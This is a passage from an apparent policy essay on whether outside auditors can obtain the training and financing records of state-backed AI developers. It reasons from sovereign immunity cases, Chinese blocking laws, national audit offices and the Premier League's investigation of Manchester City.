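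The argument relies on the study's untested assumption that auditing works best when the type of auditor fits the conditions of the industry. The nine regimes show where governments audit directly, but politics or an old disaster may have led them to do so. If so, the pattern is weak evidence about what would work for AI. The premise that AI audits are critical seems stronger, since they involve secret models, expensive checks and risks to people outside the company.

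Financing records fit poorly into the recommended division of work. They look like a matter of company governance, which Stein and colleagues would largely leave to private firms. But a sovereign fund's agreements may be highly sensitive, and checking them is expensive if the fund holds the only copies. By the test's criteria, state ownership is therefore a reason for more public involvement. Officials wouldn't have to judge every document, though. As with football's outside experts, a private auditor could judge the records if a law gave it the power to demand them.

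### Cost, delay and capture

Statutory regulators are expensive. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Premier League clubs face bulk of £20.3m regulator bill* that the football regulator wants £20.3 million a year from clubs, including £18.3 million to run an organisation of 100 staff. An earlier official assessment put annual running costs at no more than £10.2 million. The new figure is still about 0.2 percent of the game's £9 billion revenue. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that an AI regulator might need hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction. But Brundage and colleagues' deeper private audits would be expensive too, and an auditor funded by a compulsory levy doesn't lose income by annoying the firm it audits. The football regulator's £1 million litigation reserve may be a greater worry, because it looks small for a legal fight with a club whose owner can spend almost without limit.

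Legislation is also slow. More than four years passed between the Super League attempt and the football law, partly because the first bill ran out of time before the 2024 general election, as HSF Kramer's *Regulating the beautiful game* recounts. Clubs won't need licences until more than six years after the attempt. AI developers could replace several generations of models in that time. A broadly worded power helps because it lets a regulator request new kinds of records without new legislation. But an auditor that lacks such a power and needs access this year has to use a contract.

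The audited industry may also capture its regulator, so that the regulator serves the industry's interests. The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the large firms the PCAOB oversees. He ordered a consultation expected to ask which parts of a delayed quality-control standard were unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that by August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. None of this proves capture, since a regulator needs people who understand auditing and the changes may have other motives. But the government control that the Supreme Court required in 2010 makes it easier for an unsympathetic administration to weaken the PCAOB.

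A private body is not much safer when its members write the rules and fund it, but a regulator that answers to the same government as a state-owned developer has a more direct conflict of interest.

### The border

A regulator outside the owning state avoids that conflict but may be unable to obtain the records. Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) can demand documents from the person under investigation "or any other person", and failure to comply is a crime. But the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the SFO could not use this power to make KBR, an American company with no business or presence in the UK, produce documents held abroad, according to Travers Smith's *The SFO's not so long arm*. The wording of the football regulator's power over any "person" is similarly broad, and a court might limit it in the same way.

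The Supreme Court left Parliament to decide how far such laws extend. Parliament could therefore write an AI law that expressly covered foreign owners, much as Congress did with foreign accounting firms in section 106. The law would still be hard to enforce against a fund with no staff or property in Britain.

A regulator could instead order the developer's British subsidiary to obtain the fund's records. If the fund refused, the subsidiary might argue that it had a reasonable excuse for not producing them. If the regulator rejected that argument, it could fine the subsidiary or, if the law allowed, ban the developer from selling in Britain. A ban would increase the pressure to comply, but the developer could still leave the British market and keep its records closed.

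## The view that only the owning state can open the records

Supporters of the third view argue that if a government holds a record, or the company holding it will obey that government before any foreign court, outsiders will see the record only when the government agrees. Fining or banning a developer's British subsidiary doesn't give outsiders access to a ministry's files in another country. Supporters expect most serious disputes over a state-backed developer to end at this obstacle.

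Governments that own developers have several reasons to refuse foreign auditors. They can say that an auditor who demands a fund's or ministry's papers is claiming authority over a state that never accepted it. They can also cite military secrecy, since a computing cluster may serve both the armed forces and paying customers, and a complete log would list the work it did for both. They may worry that someone will steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Governments may also complain of unequal treatment if the auditors come from countries whose own developers keep their military work closed.

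These reasons don't all justify the same amount of secrecy. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep weights inside the developer's building, but not to withhold a loan agreement. Military secrecy might justify hiding what a computing job did but not how many chip-hours it used, though a rival could learn something even from the total. Auditing both sides could solve the problem of unequal treatment. Only the argument from sovereignty covers every record, and its legal force depends on whether courts treat the developer or its owner as a state.

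Sceptics of foreign audits may reject all these reasons and still expect governments to refuse. They conclude that states must negotiate access with one another, as they do for nuclear safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter a country under an agreement its government has signed, and the government can object to individual inspectors. On this view, a private audit body could do the technical work, but only after governments settled the terms.

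### When a company counts as the state

Sovereign immunity has two parts. Immunity from jurisdiction prevents a court from hearing a case against a state, and immunity from execution prevents a court from seizing the state's property to enforce a judgment.

In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 governs civil cases against foreign states, and it defines "foreign state" to include any agency or instrumentality of one. To qualify, a body must be a separate legal person and must not be an American company or one created under a third country's law. It must also be either an organ of the state or a company in which the state owns a majority of the shares. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that the state must own that majority directly, not through another company, when the lawsuit begins.

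This makes HUMAIN's status doubtful, because a sovereign wealth fund holds its controlling stake. If a court treated the fund as a separate legal person rather than part of the Saudi government itself, HUMAIN would have to show that it was an organ of the state. G42, which has no published state majority, would need the same argument, and DeepSeek, which its founder controls, could hardly make it. The Saudi fund has a stronger claim to immunity, which it has already raised in American litigation over golf. American immunity law may therefore protect the owner's financing records better than the developer's training records.

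Ownership matters less in Britain. Under the *State Immunity Act 1978*, the state includes the head of state acting in a public capacity, the government and its departments. A body that is distinct from the government's executive organs and can sue or be sued is a "separate entity". It is immune only if the case concerns something it did in exercising sovereign authority and the state itself would have been immune. A state-owned company that sells an ordinary chatbot would probably not be immune, even if the government held every share.

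The same legal separation can make it hard for an auditor to enforce a court judgment. The Department of Justice (2017) explained in a Supreme Court brief that someone with a judgment against a foreign state ordinarily can't seize the property of the state's agencies to enforce it. An auditor who won a penalty against a ministry therefore normally couldn't collect it from the state's AI company.

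### Commercial activity and consent

A state can lose its immunity from jurisdiction by engaging in commerce. American courts can hear a case against a foreign state if it is based on the state's commercial activity in the United States, or on an act in the United States connected with the state's commercial activity elsewhere. They can also hear a case based on an act abroad if the act is connected with the state's commercial activity abroad and has a direct effect in the United States.

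Under the U.S. Code, a court judges whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. If a ministry rents 20,000 AI chips from a cloud company, the rental is commercial even if the ministry wants them for weapons research. The military purpose doesn't make the deal immune, although a court may protect secret information on other grounds. Showing a connection with the United States can be harder. A Saudi fund's agreement with a Saudi company about machines in Riyadh may lack a legally sufficient connection.

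The British Act's list of commercial transactions includes contracts for services and "any loan or other transaction for the provision of finance". The list therefore covers both a fund's loan to a developer and a contract for an audit.

States can also consent to a court's authority. In the United States a waiver can be explicit or implied, and a state can withdraw it only as the waiver allows. In Britain a state can submit through a written agreement, but choosing British law to govern a contract isn't enough. A state that agrees in writing to arbitration also loses its immunity from court proceedings about that arbitration. An AI association that persuaded a government to sign its rules could therefore ask an English court to support the tribunal.

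Getting the documents would still be difficult. Under section 13 of the *State Immunity Act 1978*, a court can't fine or imprison anyone for a state's refusal to disclose a document in proceedings to which the state is a party. It also can't issue an injunction against the state without the state's written consent, and agreeing to the court's jurisdiction doesn't count as consent. The association could write a specific consent into its rules, but the section lets states consent to injunctions and seizure of property, and doesn't mention consent to fines for withholding documents. A judge might therefore order a ministry to produce a loan agreement and be unable to punish it for refusing.

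A separate state company sued over ordinary business doesn't get this protection. An association that wants enforceable access in Britain should therefore seek a signature from the company or fund that holds the records, as well as any promise from the ministry above it.

### Argentina's bank records

The leading American decision on records about a state's money came from a creditor's long effort to collect a debt from Argentina. Argentina defaulted on its foreign debt in 2001. NML Capital, which held some of its bonds, refused to exchange them for less valuable ones, won 11 lawsuits in New York, and was owed about $2.5 billion. In 2010, to find property it could seize, NML subpoenaed Bank of America and Banco de la Nación Argentina, an Argentine state bank with a New York branch, for account histories, balances and records of transfers around the world.

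In *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital, Ltd* (2014), Argentina argued that its immunity protected information about property outside the United States. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–1. Justice Scalia reasoned that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 grants only immunity from jurisdiction, which Argentina had waived in its bond agreement, and immunity from execution, which covers only property in the United States. He found nothing in the Act that protects a state from requests for information after a judgment.

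Scalia also accepted that NML was asking so broadly because it didn't yet know what Argentina owned or where. An auditor looking for undeclared machines has much the same reason to ask broadly, but the English court in *VXJ* refused a request this broad.

NML had a large advantage over an auditor, though, because it already held valid judgments, while a private audit body that merely suspects a hidden training run has no judgment to enforce. The US Supreme Court also assumed, without deciding, that ordinary procedure allowed such a wide search. Judges can still weigh the burden on a foreign state and the respect due to it. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have limited the search to property used commercially unless NML proved that other countries allowed more.

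The US government sided with Argentina on this point. It warned that sweeping orders would invade other states' sovereignty and that foreign courts might treat the United States the same way. Governments with nothing to hide can also fear unequal treatment, and the US government might raise this concern again if a foreign court demanded records about American military AI.

Bank of America negotiated a narrower request, while Banco de la Nación Argentina neither negotiated nor complied, despite a court order. An auditor with a similar order would do better to start with a private bank that has a large American business to protect.

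### A state-owned bank and a daily fine

In 2018, Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation used a federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that investigates crimes with prosecutors, to demand records from an unnamed company wholly owned by a foreign government. CNN (2020) later identified the company as an Egyptian bank and reported that prosecutors suspected but never proved a link between the bank and a contribution to Donald Trump's campaign.

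The company claimed immunity and said that disclosure would break its own country's law. District Judge Beryl Howell rejected both arguments, held the company in contempt and set a fine of $50,000 a day, suspended during its appeal. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena* (2019). The judges assumed, without deciding, that the 1976 Act covers criminal cases, and found a "reasonable probability" that the records concerned commercial activity abroad with a direct effect in the United States. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2019, according to SCOTUSblog's *In re Grand Jury Subpoena*. In 2023, in a case about the Turkish state bank Halkbank, the Court ruled that the Act doesn't apply to criminal proceedings, so any immunity from them depends on judge-made law.

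The company had to prove that its home country's law prevented it from complying. It first offered two short statements from lawyers it had hired, then a late one from a regulator in that country. None cited a decision by the country's courts, and the D.C. Circuit was unconvinced. A developer that relies on a secrecy law will need better evidence, but a government that wants to protect the developer can probably supply it.

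A separate opinion by Judge Williams makes the case a less reliable precedent for AI audits. Prosecutors had served the demand on the company's office in the United States, and argued that because the company did considerable business there, it had to produce files held anywhere in the world. Williams called this theory outdated, "to put it charitably", but the company had never objected to it. A developer with better legal advice would object, and might avoid producing its foreign records even if it had no immunity.

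The fines began on 15 January 2019. In early February the company handed over about 950 pages, and Howell stopped the fines that month, according to CNN (2019). Prosecutors thought the company was still holding records back, and Howell acknowledged an "unexplained gap". The prosecutors asked her to increase the fine, at one point to $300,000 a day, but in April she ruled that the company was no longer in contempt.

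This is fairly good evidence against the strongest form of the third view. A foreign state's company fought a demand through the courts, lost, and produced records. The fine may have mattered less than the defeat, since three weeks at $50,000 a day is only $1.05 million and it is unclear whether the company paid anything. No one outside the company could confirm that the 950 pages were complete. The Washington Post (2024) reported that in the same period, early 2019, investigators learned of a cash withdrawal of nearly $10 million from the state-run National Bank of Egypt. The timing suggests a connection with the subpoena but doesn't establish one. The investigation closed in 2020 without charges.

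Collecting a fine is harder than imposing one. The D.C. Circuit treated the two as separate powers and left collection for "a later day". To seize a foreign state's property in the United States, a creditor must generally show that the state uses it there for commercial activity and that another exception, such as a waiver, applies. OpenJurist's *28 USC 1610* includes a separate provision for state agencies engaged in commerce, but no provision helps against a fund with no American property. The holder of the records can also wait for the grand jury's service to end. Its demands then expire and related fines stop growing, according to The Week's *Robert Mueller's grand jury is still 'continuing robustly,' prosecutor says*.

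### Laws that forbid disclosure

The Egyptian bank apparently made a second argument based on foreign law, that Chinese law might stop its lawyers from searching for records in China. This account comes from emptywheel's *An Egyptian Bank Claimed Details of a Suspected $10 Million Payment*, a commentator's reading of court papers unsealed later. China has several blocking laws that could affect an AI audit. Such laws forbid handing specified records to foreigners without official permission.

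| Chinese rule | What requires permission | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Law, Article 177, in force since 2020 | Providing documents and materials about securities business activities | Anyone abroad |
| Data Security Law, Article 36, in force since 2021 | Providing data stored in China | Foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies |
| Confidentiality rules for overseas listings, in force since March 2023 | Disclosing state secrets or taking advisers' working papers out of mainland China | Securities firms, accountants, other advisers and foreign regulators |

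Article 177 also bars foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in China. Under the 2023 rules, they must conduct inspections through official cooperation with Chinese regulators, and a company must get Chinese approval before it cooperates. These rules replaced a 2009 version under which Chinese regulators were to lead on-site inspections.

If a transfer made without the authorisation Article 36 requires has serious consequences, the company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence. The individuals responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. A manager in Hangzhou who receives an American court order may therefore have to break either American or Chinese law, and will usually have more to fear from China, where they live.

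In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court said that a blocking law doesn't remove an American court's power to order a party before it to produce evidence. The court should weigh both countries' interests, the importance of the documents and other ways of getting the information. This makes it easier to get the records if the developer has an American business that it needs to keep.

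A private auditor may have an advantage here, because Article 36 restricts transfers to foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies, and it is neither. DeepSeek could perhaps let such an auditor inspect some training records in China without permission under that article, as long as the auditor didn't pass them to a foreign authority. Laws on state secrets and data exports might still prevent it. The 2023 rules don't apply to DeepSeek while it isn't seeking an overseas listing, though Article 177 might cover documents about its share sales. An auditor would need Chinese legal advice on each class of record.

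None of the three rules bans disclosure outright. Chinese officials can give permission, and did so in 2022 for American inspections of accounting firms, under the threat of delistings. The third view is therefore right that the owning state must agree in such cases, but foreign governments can influence its decision.

### The state's own auditors

A government that won't open the records to foreigners may offer its own auditors' findings instead. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and can examine federal agencies' records. Where a law or agreement gives it access to the records of a private recipient of federal money, it can subpoena them and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. For negotiated federal contracts, this access generally covers records directly related to the contract and lasts for three years after the final payment.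 It would not normally cover a developer's agreements with its other investors.

The GAO can have less access when the Pentagon buys AI through an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids most ordinary purchasing rules. OpenAI received one worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Under the law at that time, an agreement for a prototype costing more than $5 million normally had to give the GAO access to the participants' records. The requirement didn't apply to a participant that, in the previous year, had made no other agreement allowing a government audit. If a participant's only recent government agreements were of similar flexible kinds, the GAO could see only the types of records those agreements had made available. Officials could also waive the requirement in the public interest. Companies new to government work, which these agreements are meant to attract, could therefore receive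 large sums with little or no right of audit.

The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) reports to Parliament. The *National Audit Act 1983* gives its head access to government departments' documents to study whether they spend money well, and a 2003 order extended access to documents held by many grant recipients and contractors. The NAO can't question the merits of a policy's objectives. It could examine whether the recipient of a computing grant bought the promised machines, but wouldn't ordinarily check whether the recipient had trained an undisclosed model on them.

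Both offices publish most of their reports, so foreign readers can use the findings, but neither office has a general duty to show foreign auditors the underlying evidence. The GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency does, and it does not release classified reports to the public. National audit offices sometimes carry out parallel or joint audits with foreign counterparts, but each normally relies on its own country's access powers. Joint work on an AI developer would need a further agreement about what the offices could exchange.

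### Can a state audit its own developer?

The conflict of interest in a self-audit is greatest where the audit office answers to the government that owns the developer. China's National Audit Office is part of the State Council, the country's cabinet, and works under the premier. Saudi Arabia's General Court of Audit reports to the king. Either office may be able to demand records that no foreigner will see, but has little freedom to publish a finding its government wants to suppress.

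An office that answers to a legislature is more independent, but it can still fail to get records from the executive. The GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002 because the GAO's head lacked standing to sue. Congress strengthened the GAO's right to go to court in 2017, but the GAO still cannot sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, an exception that could matter for AI.

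Self-audit is more useful for detecting a training run hidden from the government than one the government ordered. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has hidden a run from its government, and a separate 10 percent chance that the government ordered a secret run. Suppose also that the state's auditor would report 90 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden run falls to about 1 percent, while the chance of a government-ordered run falls only to about 9 percent. The figures are invented, but a foreign government worried about the second possibility would learn almost nothing from a clean audit.

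If foreign specialists could watch the state's auditors collect the logs and could choose some of the samples themselves, a clean result would be more informative. This would also meet some of the owner's objections, because the weights and most of the records could stay in the building. But the owner would have to admit the specialists and let them report any refusal, and a government that had ordered the secret run would have a strong reason to keep them out.

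## Does a duty to cooperate produce the records? The Manchester City case

The Premier League, the top division of English men's football, is a private company owned by its 20 clubs. It has no statutory power to demand documents, and its power to investigate comes from rules that LawInSport's *Premier League V Manchester City case* describes as "contractual in nature". The clubs vote on those rules every year. A club that joins promises to cooperate with inquiries and to treat the League with the utmost good faith. The League is therefore a private audit body, and its dispute with Manchester City is probably the best test so far of whether a contractual duty can give such a body access to the financial records of a company whose very rich owner is close to a government.

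Manchester City doesn't formally belong to a state. Its owner during the disputed seasons was Abu Dhabi United Group Investment & Development (ADUG), a private investment company that bought the club in 2008. According to KSL's *Investigators say a money trail ultimately exposed Manchester City's financial schemes*, ADUG is "ultimately owned by" Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of the ruling family. He is now vice-president and deputy prime minister of the United Arab Emirates. The state was directly involved mainly through sponsors. Etihad Airways was a state-owned airline, and the federal government held most of the telecoms company Etisalat. The club resembles G42 more than HUMAIN, because a senior official links it to the government but no majority state stake has been published.

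### The leak and UEFA's case

UEFA, European football's governing body, had queried several of City's agreements with sponsors in late 2013 and settled with the club in May 2014 without making findings, according to Mondaq's *Premier League 114 V Manchester City 1* (2026). In November 2018 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* began publishing internal club emails that a Portuguese hacker had obtained. The emails suggested that Sheikh Mansour's own money had reached the club as sponsorship income. The club said the material was out of context and "purportedly hacked or stolen", according to MailOnline's *Special report on City's fight in high court*.

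The emails meant that investigators could ask for specific records. An investigator who only thinks a club's income looks high has to request every sponsorship record, but one who has read an email about a particular payment can ask for the original message, the replies and the bank record.

UEFA's financial control body concluded that ADUG had arranged £30 million of payments that the club attributed to Etisalat, according to The Independent's *UEFA's Man City probe ruled £30m from owners disguised as sponsor money*. The club's lawyers said that a broker named Jaber Mohammed had made two payments of £15 million, in 2012 and 2013, and that Etisalat had repaid the club's owners in 2015. UEFA would have needed records from the broker, Etisalat and ADUG to check this account, but none of them was a club that had promised to cooperate with it.

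In February 2020 UEFA banned City from its competitions for two seasons and fined it €30 million. The club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Switzerland, which overturned the ban in July and cut the fine to €10 million. The arbitrators found that City had shown "blatant disregard" for the investigation and called its failure to cooperate a severe breach, according to AFP's *CAS reveals Man City ignored UEFA investigation, but did not breach FFP* (2020). But they held that UEFA had not proved that the club had disguised its owner's money as sponsorship.

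UEFA's case had suffered partly from its own rules, which barred charges more than five years old, including those over the Etisalat payments. UEFA had also stopped pressing some of its requests for further documents because it wanted a ruling before the next season's competitions, so it never learned whether those documents would have changed the result. A tribunal has less reason to draw an adverse inference from a missing document when the other side has stopped asking for it. The club did give the arbitrators originals of leaked emails that it had withheld from UEFA's investigators, and it called witnesses who denied the allegations.

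The penalties also gave a club a reason to withhold records that it expected to prove the main charge, because withholding them carried a smaller penalty. UEFA had imposed a two-year ban and a €30 million fine for disguised funding and non-cooperation together, while the fine for non-cooperation alone was eventually €10 million. There is no proof that City reasoned this way, and CAS did not find that the withheld records were damaging.

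Penalties for non-cooperation can be lighter still. 39 Essex Chambers (2026) summarise a 2025 case in which the Football Association (FA), which governs the game in England, accused a player of deliberately collecting yellow cards. The FA failed to prove the main charges but proved two charges of non-cooperation. The player received a warning and a reprimand, and the FA had to pay 90 percent of the costs.

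### The League goes to arbitration for the documents

The Premier League opened its own investigation in December 2018. City refused to hand over certain documents, and in 2019 the League began a private arbitration to get them. The club objected that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction and did not appear impartial. The arbitrators rejected both objections and ordered the club to produce documents and information.

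City took its objections to the High Court, where Mrs Justice Moulder ruled against the club in *Manchester City Football Club v Football Association Premier League* (2021). The Jersey Evening Post reported that her judgment described the League's criticism of City's tactical approach to the investigation.

The public learned this only because of a second dispute. The club and the League both wanted the judgment kept private, but Moulder decided to publish it, and the Court of Appeal agreed with her in July 2021. Lord Justice Males found it surprising, and a matter of legitimate public concern, that the investigation had made so little progress after two and a half years, during which City had won the league twice.

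These judgments support the view that an agreement is enough, at least in law, to compel a party to produce its records. The League obtained an order for documents against a very wealthy club using only a contract and the ordinary law of arbitration, and it did not first have to show that the club had broken the financial rules. But enforcing its right to see the documents took years, and the club could use each legal step to delay the next.

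Arbitration also hides disputes from outsiders. It is generally confidential, and when the League charged City in February 2023, it announced only which rules the club had allegedly broken and when, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Manchester City v the Premier League*. A bank or sponsor reading City's accounts in 2020 might not have known that the League was fighting to see the documents behind them. A customer of an AI developer could be equally unaware of a dispute if the developer's audit contract sent disputes to confidential arbitration and did not let the auditor disclose that it had been refused records.

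### What the commission found

An independent three-person disciplinary commission heard the charges over 42 days between September and December 2024. By then the League had access to a great deal of evidence. The Premier League Disciplinary Commission's *The Football Association Premier League Limited and Manchester City Football Club Limited* records that the parties searched "many millions of documents" and disclosed a vast number of them. The club did most of that work. The League relied on statements from six witnesses, and the club on statements or documentary evidence from 24. The core documents alone ran to tens of thousands of pages.

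In *VXJ*, the High Court refused to make two outside companies search their archives for broad categories of documents. City faced a much wider search because it was a party to the proceedings and had agreed to the rules that governed them.

The League published a redacted version of the commission's main decision on 29 September 2026. The commission found every financial charge proven. It also upheld three of the four alleged breaches of the duties to cooperate and act in good faith, and concluded that the club had made "concerted efforts to stop and frustrate the PL investigation", according to the Premier League. City denies wrongdoing and has appealed.

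The commission called the arrangement a "Disguised Funding Scheme". For each sponsorship, the sponsor owed a "base sum", ADUG paid a "tagged sum" on top, and the club recorded the total as income from the sponsor. Sports Mole's *How Manchester City's £830m disguised funding scheme became central* says the club devised the plan in early 2010, when its own documents showed that it was struggling to sign commercial deals and it feared reporting the largest loss in the league's history. The table gives figures from Sports Illustrated's *Seven Takeaways From Official Report Into Man City's Nine Years of Cheating* for selected seasons.

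| Season | Recorded fees (£m) | Paid by sponsors (£m) | Paid by ADUG (£m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2009/10 | 27.00 | 4.50 | 22.50 |
| 2010/11 | 41.25 | 12.75 | 28.50 |
| 2011/12 | 86.75 | 16.00 | 70.75 |
| 2013/14 | 127.50 | 16.00 | 111.50 |
| 2015/16 | 136.17 | 16.00 | 120.17 |
| 2017/18 | 145.73 | 11.00 | 134.73 |
| All nine seasons | 949.94 | 119.25 | 830.69 |

City reported £949.94 million from these deals over the nine seasons. Subtracting the £830.69 million that the commission attributed to ADUG leaves £119.25 million of genuine sponsorship, or about 13 percent of the reported total. The League's figure of more than £900 million includes other arrangements. One involved Fordham, a company that bought the players' image rights with ADUG's money. The commission found that this overstated the club's income by £24.5 million and understated its expenses by £49.4 million. Three other arrangements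 kept £16.77 million of pay out of the accounts. Together with the disguised sponsorship, these amounts come to about £921 million.

The source of the money mattered because football's spending rules treated sponsorship as income and an owner's investment as capital. The League let a club lose up to £105 million over three years, but the owner had to cover any loss above £15 million with equity. City reported a pre-tax profit of £10.4 million for 2017/18. Without ADUG's £134.73 million, it would have reported a loss of about £124.3 million for that one season.

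According to the commission, City was also £9.9 million short of meeting UEFA's rules in late May 2013, days before its financial year ended. To close the gap, the club amended several sponsorship agreements, partly to add bonuses for events that had already happened, without approaching the declared sponsors. An auditor who saw only the finished agreements would have had trouble detecting this. Drafts and emails could show when and why the club wrote the new terms.

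The commission gave two alternative grounds in case it was wrong to call the agreements shams. It found that the tagged sums were in substance owner investment. It also found that the fees were far above fair market value (the price an unconnected sponsor would have paid) and that City would still have failed the League's and UEFA's tests if it had counted only that value. The second ground matters for audits of financing because it does not depend on tracing the money to ADUG.

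### The claim that the government had paid

City argued that the sponsors had always owed the full fees and that ADUG had paid no part of them. When the sponsors needed help, the club said, they applied to the Abu Dhabi government, which paid through the crown prince's office, the Crown Prince's Court. On this account, the League had mistaken government assistance to the sponsors for investment by the club's owner.

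The commission rejected the explanation as untrue. It thought the club had produced it very late and had "concocted" it "well after the event" to hide the scheme, as Leigh and Knowles (2026) also report in *Beyond The Pitch*. The season-by-season figures, if correct, fit that conclusion. The sponsors' combined contribution was exactly £16 million in each of five successive seasons, while ADUG's rose from £70.75 million to £120.17 million. Occasional requests for government help would probably have produced a less regular pattern. But the figures are part of the commission's findings, so they aren't independent evidence against the club's explanation.

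The League and the club both asked the commission to draw inferences from missing witnesses and documents, and the League's case also depended partly on circumstantial evidence. But the commission said it required "strong, cogent evidence" for each charge, and it relied mainly on witness testimony and documents written at or near the time. Adverse inferences therefore seem to have supplemented the case at most. The witnesses who did appear may have done the club more harm. The commission thought most witnesses were doing their best, but it found that several important ones had given false evidence, some of them knowingly.

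If the government had paid, as the club claimed, its payment records might have cleared the club. The League had no power to demand papers from the Crown Prince's Court, but the club had good reason to ask for them, and a friendly government could have supplied them. Whatever evidence the club obtained did not persuade the commission. City's chief executive, Ferran Soriano, maintains that bank statements and money transfers show the money did not come from the owner, according to Sports Mole.

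A state's control of its records therefore does not always help the company it supports. Secrecy protects the company while an auditor has little evidence, but once the auditor can make a strong case, the company may need the state's records more than the auditor does.

### The appeal and the unpublished reasons

City lodged its appeal on 1 October 2026, saying that the decision contained "clear material errors, of law, principle and fact", according to NDTV Profit's *Manchester City Appeals Independent Commission Decision Over Premier League Rule Breaches* (2026). A separate three-person board hears the appeal. Sports Illustrated's *'Most Likely Outcome' to Man City Appeal, Sanctions Already Decided*, citing The Times, reported that a five-day private hearing would start in the week of 7 December, with a ruling due about 30 days later. The board reviews the evidence that the commission saw,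 and any new evidence needs the board's permission.

The commission has not yet decided the penalty. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Manchester City appeal expected in December* that it is expected to do so in 2027 if the appeal fails. The commission can impose an unlimited fine, deduct points or recommend that the League expel the club. City could still go to the High Court after the appeal, but Leigh and Knowles say it could argue only that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction or that a serious irregularity had caused substantial injustice. The League's rules exclude an appeal to the court on a point of law.

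The published decision is about 40 pages long. According to Harris (2026) in *REVEALED*, its 37 appendices contain most of the evidence and reasoning, and the full text is "closer to 1,000 pages than 40". The League says it will publish the appendices as soon as it can, but it had not done so by late October.

The legal commentator Green, in *The diabolical defending of Manchester City*, accepts that readers have to take the conclusions at face value until they can see the workings. He still thinks the decision looks "fairly appeal-proof", because the commission's alternative findings would leave the club in breach even if it had not intended to deceive. That seems a reasonable view of the decision's structure. It is harder for an outsider to assess whether the evidence supports each finding, and the findings could change on appeal.

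### Rules on deals with owner-linked sponsors

The seasons in the case all came before the League's present controls on associated party transactions, which are deals between a club and companies linked to its owner. The League introduced these controls in December 2021, two months after a group led by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund bought Newcastle United. A club has to submit a covered deal to the League, which assesses whether the price exceeds fair market value. If it does, the club can count only the fair value towards its spending limits.

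City challenged these rules in a separate arbitration, which Travers Smith's *Manchester City v the Premier League* describes. In 2024 the tribunal accepted that the League could control such deals but found parts of the rules unlawful, because they left out cheap loans from shareholders and because clubs couldn't see the League's comparison data before it made a decision. The League amended the rules that November, and in February 2025 the tribunal declared the earlier version void. City and the League settled in September 2025, and City accepted that the current rules were valid.

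A private body can make up for some missing records by assessing whether a deal was fairly priced. Suppose a state company pays an AI developer $200 million a year for a service that other customers could buy for $20 million. An association could treat the other $180 million as state support without proving which ministry or fund supplied it. It would need the contract and a fair comparison, both of which the developer might be able to provide. But a price assessment can't reveal a deal that the developer never submits, and an unusual service may have no good comparison.

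The tribunal's objections would matter to an AI association too. If the association judged a developer's contracts against secret data, or counted support from governments but not from rich private shareholders, the developer would have a reason to challenge the rules instead of answering questions. Because of City's challenge, the League had to defend its controls in litigation while the disciplinary case was still undecided.

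### Leicester, Chelsea and the effect of state backing

Private owners can also make records hard to get. Leicester City, which belongs to a Thai family business, King Power, escaped a case through the wording of a contract, without help from a government. The League first accused it of overspending in the period to 2022/23. In September 2024 an appeal board threw out the case because Leicester had already left the division when the relevant accounting period ended on 30 June 2023, so the League's rules no longer applied to it.

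Leicester returned to the Premier League for the 2024/25 season. In May 2025 the League accused it of overspending again, missing the 31 December 2024 deadline for its accounts, and failing to give full and prompt help with the League's inquiries. A commission imposed a six-point deduction in February 2026, by which time Leicester had been relegated again. The case took about nine months to decide after the charges, compared with more than three and a half years for City's. It was also much simpler, since it covered a single assessment period and involved no search for disguised payments from an owner.

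Chelsea's case is different because its new owners reported the breaches themselves. A group led by the investor Todd Boehly and the investment firm Clearlake bought the club from Roman Abramovich in 2022 and told the authorities about payments made under his ownership. 39 Essex Chambers reports that third parties made more than £47.5 million of undisclosed payments between 2011 and 2018. In March 2026 Chelsea agreed with the League to a £10 million fine and a one-year ban on first-team signings, which the League suspended for two years.

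The FA also charged Chelsea, which accepted 74 breaches of its rules on agents and investments by third parties. An FA commission fined the club another £10 million and deducted points, and Chelsea appealed the decision (FA, 2026). The commission praised the parties' cooperation and delivered its written reasons within five months of the charge letter (FA, 2026). It concluded that even a serious and complex case need not be slow when everyone cooperates.

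Chelsea's new owners had less to protect than City's because they were disclosing conduct from before they bought the club, while Sheikh Mansour has controlled City since 2008. A state-backed developer might therefore become more open after a sale, as G42 perhaps would if American buyers bought a majority stake. For that to happen, the sale would have to include the old records, and the buyers would need to expect more trouble from hiding past misconduct than from reporting it.

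The early results give other clubs mixed incentives to cooperate. By December 2026 Chelsea had accepted a record League fine, while City had received no League penalty. City may still face a much heavier penalty, and the two clubs' conduct differed greatly in scale. But a club deciding whether to cooperate has to weigh a quick punishment against a larger one that might come years later or never.

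These cases don't isolate the effect of state backing. City also had more money at stake, more years to account for and a better-funded defence than Leicester, and its owner had not changed. A private billionaire could have paid for much the same legal fight. State connections probably mattered more in the funding arrangements than in the legal fight. An ordinary owner who wants to disguise an investment has to find companies willing to sign inflated contracts, while Abu Dhabi's ruling family had influence over several large state companies. The same connections let the club argue that a government had paid the money.

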